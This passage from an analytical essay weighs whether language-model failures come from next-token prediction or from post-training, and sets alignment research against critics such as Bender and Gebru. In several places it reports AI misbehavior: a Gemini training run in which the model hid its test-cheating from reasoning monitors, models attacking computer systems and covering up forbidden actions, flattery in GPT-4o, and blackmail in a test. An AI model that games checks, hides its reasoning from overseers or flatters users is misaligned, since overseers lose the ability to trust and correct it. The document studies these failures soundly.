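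Good results on known failures may not extend to unknown ones. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic now spends much of its time investigating why models misbehave, including cases where Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His assessment came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had found that training on advice about dilemmas carried over to new situations much better than practicing the test.

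### A penalty that made cheating less visible

Post-training can also make a failure harder to detect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. Of the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

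Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If cheating itself rose by that much, every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly admitted cases fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by how often the model wrote about cheating would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

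In a comparable run, Google prevented the scoring process from seeing the model's reasoning, and the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty in later training, rather than next-token prediction, caused the model to stop mentioning its cheating. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra cheating, since any reward with a loophole could do that. The run was small and did not contribute to a released model, so its percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon.

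This also affects how well researchers can trace other failures, because they often rely on a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Six failures compared

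The table below lists what each account predicts. The second column lists what to expect if failures come from next-token prediction or the text the model learns to imitate, and the third lists what to expect if they come from a gap between what training rewards and what users want.

| Failure | Expected if prediction is at fault | Expected if the gap is at fault | What has helped | How firmly the evidence assigns a cause |
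|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Base models guess facts that follow no pattern | Chatbots keep guessing because tests and rewards favor it | Human feedback, which roughly halved invented details in InstructGPT | Firmly to prediction in base models; weakly to grading in chatbots |
| Biased or toxic text | Models reproduce the prejudices in their training text | Models stop once training discourages it | For toxic text, labels in pretraining or a suitable prompt; InstructGPT's bias barely changed | Fairly firmly to indiscriminate imitation for toxic text; uncertain for bias |
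| Ignored instructions | Models cannot work out what a user wants, even after more training | Models can, but continue the document instead | Imitating good answers, then RLHF | Firmly to the gap |
| Failed lookahead | Models never learn the hard first step, because training reveals it | No failure, since the right path also has the lowest loss | Predicting several tokens ahead, reversing the path or practicing on easier versions | Firmly to the training method in small puzzles; hardly at all in large models |
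| Flattery | Base models already agree with opinions in a document | Flattery grows when the reward depends on approval | Withdrawing the GPT-4o update; targeted post-training | Fairly firmly to rewards for GPT-4o; for other models it varies |
| Gamed tests | Models cheat because people in their training text do | Cheating grows when a flawed check rewards it | Explicitly forbidding the model to open the answers | Moderately to the gap |

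Failing to follow instructions is the failure most plausibly explained by a gap between predicting text and doing what users want, because only a little further training made InstructGPT much better at following them. Part of that training was still next-token prediction, on good answers instead of web pages.

Failure to look ahead is the strongest case for blaming how models learn to predict. The right path is what the user wants and also lowers the loss, so there is no mismatch to correct, and the small models that failed had no preference training. Even so, some of the fixes kept next-token prediction.

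Models invent facts for different reasons at different stages of training. The hallucination bound applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues also claim that grading leads chatbots to keep guessing, but they did not test this. Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 is not a test of the claim either, because Anthropic could have changed many things between the two versions.

In the Gemini comparison, the fine-tuned models gamed tests about as often as the released ones. This complicates the obvious explanation that models learn to game tests during reinforcement learning, where the reward is a program's test result. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source if the fine-tuning data included answers from an earlier model that had learned to cheat.

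### Why some failures have no single source

Post-training works by changing the probabilities that pretraining produced, so the effect of one stage depends on the other. Suppose base model A flatters users in 10% of its answers and base model B, trained on different text, does so in 40%. Both then get the same preference training, with a reward 0.2 points higher for flattery and β at 0.1:

| | Before preference training | After preference training |
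|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 10% | 45% |
| Base model B | 40% | 83% |

Flattery is 73 percentage points higher in model B after preference training than in model A before it. If the pretraining text is changed first, the text accounts for 30 of those points and preference training for 43. If preference training comes first, the text accounts for 38 and preference training for 35. Neither order is more correct, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the increase comes from the pretraining text.

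Odds give a more stable answer in this example. Changing the text multiplies the odds of flattery by 6, and preference training multiplies them by about 7.4, whichever change comes first. Real training is less orderly, because fine-tuning also changes a model's behavior on prompts it did not cover. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules they were supposed to follow, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents had described, so neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone would explain a model's values.

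Removing a suspected cause also does not always reveal whether a failure comes from prediction or later training. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined three traits that Gemini shows after supervised fine-tuning and other models do not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team reports that deleting fine-tuning examples that display the unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The trait may come from pretraining, or the remaining examples may still teach it in a way the filter misses.

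Repeating pretraining without the suspect text would help distinguish these possibilities, but it is expensive, so experiments that change pretraining tend to use small models. The failures that worry developers most, such as attacks on real computer systems, have appeared in large models.

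## Should the objective be repaired, or the project reconsidered?

Knowing which training stage caused each failure would help a developer fix a chatbot, but it would not settle whether the chatbot should exist. Suppose a welfare office wants to replace its advisers with a chatbot. Everyone agrees on how the model works and that it gives wrong advice in one conversation out of 200. Alignment researchers would treat the wrong advice as a gap between what the office wanted and what the model does, and try to close it. But cutting the error rate to one in 2,000 would not answer the questions that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna would ask: why the office is replacing its advisers, who saves money, and who is accountable to a person who wrongly loses benefits.

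### When a system does what its makers want

Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), describe apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, which high school students use to bully classmates. These apps are not language models, but they show a limit of the alignment account. The app does what its developer built it to do and what its user asked for, so there is no misalignment to correct. Kenton and colleagues accept this limit. They leave out deliberate misuse, job losses, misplaced trust in systems that people mistake for humans, and the tendency of the benefits to go to wealthier countries, though they call these issues important.

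Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it is more useful to look at what people do with the idea, such as avoid responsibility. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and make decisions about public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender answers that if fixed rules determine these decisions, a computer can make them. If they need judgment, which she thinks far more likely, the politicians elected to exercise it are "shirking the duty", and making Diella more accurate would not answer that objection.

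Bender also argues that AI hides human labor and concentrates wealth. She cites a report in The Verge that Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with freelance experts, had reached a valuation of $10 billion by late 2025. Post-training depends on this kind of work, so by her standards, using it to close the gap also does harm.

Much of Bender's evidence comes from systems other than language models, such as facial recognition and a tool that screens families for a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania. She complains that salespeople lump different technologies together, but she sometimes does the same. A screening tool wrongly flagging a family is weak evidence about whether a chatbot should help someone with chemistry homework, but it is much more relevant to the welfare office, where officials would also use a computer's output to decide what happens to people.

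Bender and Hanna approve of some machine learning tools, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most attention, because these tools have a narrow purpose and are well tested. In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Bender lists questions to ask about any other system. What is the input, what is the output, and could anyone get that output from that input? Whose labor built the system? How did its makers evaluate it? Who benefits, who might be harmed, and what can those people do about it? She says anybody can ask these questions without knowing how the system works.

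That is true of most of them, but whether a chatbot could give good medical advice based on a description of symptoms is a technical question that depends on what the model has learned. If everyone agreed on the technical facts, only the questions about purpose, benefit and recourse would remain.

### The argument over a pause

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and the paper's four listed authors replied three days later (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, 2023).

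They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021, but objected to the reasons given for the pause. The signatories asked, in the text reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Gebru and colleagues saw this as hype that distracted from worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought the signatories blamed the wrong party, because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

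They wanted laws instead of a pause. These laws would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are encountering synthetic media, and be accountable for their products' output.

Both sides said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. Gebru and colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants facing automated border controls.

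The people who would repair AI therefore overlap with those who would stop it. Bengio worries about dangerous capabilities and motives, and he signed a letter asking developers to stop. The letter said that companies should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Bender similarly advises buyers that if nobody can answer her questions about a system, they have a strong reason to turn it down. Both put the burden of proof on the builder, and they disagree mostly about which dangers the builder should have to rule out.

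### Whose preferences define the gap

Any measure of the gap between what a model does and what people want depends on whose wishes are used. For InstructGPT, they were mainly those of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI customers admitted from a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. For most comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all of this. They did not claim that these were the right people, and wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

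Kenton and colleagues list other possible targets, drawing on work by their co-author, the philosopher Iason Gabriel. A system could serve one person, a company, a country or all of humanity. It could be aligned with people's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, their well-being, or the values of their society. Gabriel suggests that societal values, or beliefs about them, may be the best choice.

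The choice of target affects what counts as a failure. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward, the model became more flattering. This was at least partly a success if the target was what people's choices reveal, but a failure if it was their well-being. The targets also need different data. A company can collect instructions in an afternoon, but finding out whether a chatbot is good for people might mean following users for months. For reasons like this, Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and leave the choice of values to others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, treats the question of who chooses the values and the cost of covering every new situation as the two main obstacles to RLHF.

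In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs raters might do. They might stand in for the designers, applying the company's preferences to more cases than its staff could judge. They might supply evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they might have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. Suppose seven raters find a joke harmless and three find it offensive. If they are standing in for the company, the three have probably misread its policy. If they are supplying evidence of what the public thinks, the finding is that 30% of them consider the joke offensive. If they have authority to decide, the company needs a fair way to settle the disagreement, such as a majority vote.

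Coyne classifies InstructGPT's raters as stand-ins, partly because OpenAI screened them for agreement with its researchers. A more diverse group in that role would still be applying OpenAI's preferences. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company implies that experts or the public made the choices while keeping control itself. Bender's complaint about Diella is similar, but there the blame moves to the machine instead of the raters.

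*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison of models' values with people's. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using YouGov samples matched to each country's population. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, might want a reply that draws on their faith, or a secular one. The researchers placed people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from tradition and religion to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy.

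Answers varied widely among people in every country, but not among the 21 models. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular side of one scale and the autonomy side of the other. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. They counted a person as matched if, on each scale, the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. This test is strict because people's scores centered on the balanced answers. If the scores were symmetrical and the scales unrelated, a cutoff exactly in the middle of both scales would match only about a quarter of people. The better evidence of a skew is that so many different models leaned the same way.

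Recruiting more representative raters would not fix this by itself, because raters can only choose from the answers they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional answer. Asking the model for four answers that represented "diverse values" raised this to 60%, so the models could write such answers but rarely did by default.

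Training can also exaggerate the size of a majority. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They varied the share of training examples that reflected each group's view. On questions covered in training, the models favored the larger group by more than its share of the examples. Having the models reason before answering reduced the effect.

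Balanced data did not always undo a preference a model had already learned. Further supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture returned the models to neutral, but direct preference optimization on the same mixture barely changed their preferences. The preferences also passed to other models trained on their output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer could therefore recruit raters in the right proportions and still produce a model that underrepresents the minority.

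Models without post-training may be better at representing the range of opinion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three open base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about the economy as members of groups such as Republicans or Protestants. The base models came closer to real survey results, although they shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their true size. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, which amounts to stereotyping. But the post-trained models were usually more accurate when asked for the percentages directly, so their weakness seems to be in answering as members of a group rather than in their information about what people think.

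### Repair for systems already in use

Alignment researchers can reply that more than a billion people already use AI, whether or not it should have been built. Someone who believes OpenAI should never have released ChatGPT still had a reason to want the flattering version of GPT-4o withdrawn, because it was encouraging users to act on impulse.

Bender's alternative is refusal, and at an event held by the research institute Data & Society she said that "it's very important to maintain that refusal is an option". Organized refusal can do more for other people than one person's refusal. Hanna told Hendrix about unions that had won contract terms limiting generative AI or keeping it out of their workplaces. The best known is the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Such contracts can protect workers even if the model doesn't improve, but only the workers they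 cover, and Hanna acknowledges that few American workers belong to unions.

Critics of the project could add that repairs help AI spread. If the welfare chatbot's error rate falls from one in 200 to one in 2,000, and twenty times as many people then use it, the number of people who get wrong advice doubles. But far more people also get correct advice, so whether the repair did good depends on what help they would otherwise have had.

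The alignment side also replies that refusing to discuss capability leaves severe risks unexamined. Bender and Hanna regard estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity as fantasy, and say they distract from harm to people such as Robert Williams. Detroit police arrested Williams in front of his daughters in 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a video of a thief. At a Senate forum in 2023, participants' estimates of the probability of doom reportedly ranged from 0 to 90%. A range that wide suggests that nobody can reliably calculate the figure, but it does not suggest that the risk is zero.

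Bender and Hanna have the weaker case on capability. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile blog post, says that their book's description of what AI can do fits the systems of 2020. Since the book appeared, AI systems have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and AI agents have attacked real computer systems. Bender and Hanna can fairly blame the company for such an attack, but a regulator who wants to prevent the next one has to find out before release what a model can do. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what a hospital is.

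### Comparing the remedies

People who disagree about what is wrong with language models sometimes have reason to support the same remedy.

| Remedy | What it could improve | Who has reason to support it | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and documenting training data | Stereotypes, toxic text, imitated misconduct | Bender and Gebru, alignment researchers, Bengio | Guesses about facts that follow no pattern; who chooses the data |
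| Legal accountability for builders | Harm from a model's output, whatever its technical cause | Bender and Gebru, alignment researchers | What standard the law should set |
| Post-training | Ignored instructions, toxic text, known kinds of misconduct | Alignment researchers | Whose preferences count; raters' pay and conditions |
| A new objective | Poor lookahead, inefficient learning, imitated motives | LeCun, Bengio | Who owns the system and what they use it for |
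| Changed tests | Guessing, overconfidence, use for unsuitable jobs | Kalai and colleagues, Bender and Hanna | Whether anyone acts on the results |

Legal accountability has the broadest appeal because it does not depend on a theory of meaning or training. Bender thinks nobody takes responsibility for a model's words, and a law can make a company do so. An alignment researcher can support the same law because a company that is liable for its model's false statements has a reason to train the model to answer "I don't know", even if that lowers its leaderboard score.

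Such a law would have to prevent companies from passing the blame on. Bender cites the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to an accident takes the blame and so protects the organization that built the system. A safety driver might do this for the company that built a self-driving car. If the welfare office kept one adviser to approve a thousand chatbot answers a day, that adviser could be blamed for the chatbot's mistakes.

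Curating data appeals to several camps for different reasons. Bender and Gebru want to trace a harm to its source. Tice and colleagues reduced a small model's bad choices by adding stories about well-behaved AI to its training data, which should interest anyone who worries that models imitate the motives in the text they learn from. But somebody has to decide which text is good, so curation, like post-training, raises the question of whose values count.

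A new objective would do less to address the objections of people who oppose the project as a whole. Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system for explaining what people write instead of imitating it, could be honest and free of hidden motives and still put advisers out of work. Bengio is developing it at a nonprofit, with public money promised by Canada and Germany. This partly addresses concerns about who profits, but not about what users would do with the system.

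Changing the tests could serve both sides, though they would use the results differently. Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop rewarding guesses. Bender wants systems tested rigorously before anyone uses them, in conditions that match the intended use. If a test showed that the welfare chatbot was wrong once in 200 conversations, a developer would take that as a reason to train the model further, and Bender and Hanna as a reason to keep the advisers.
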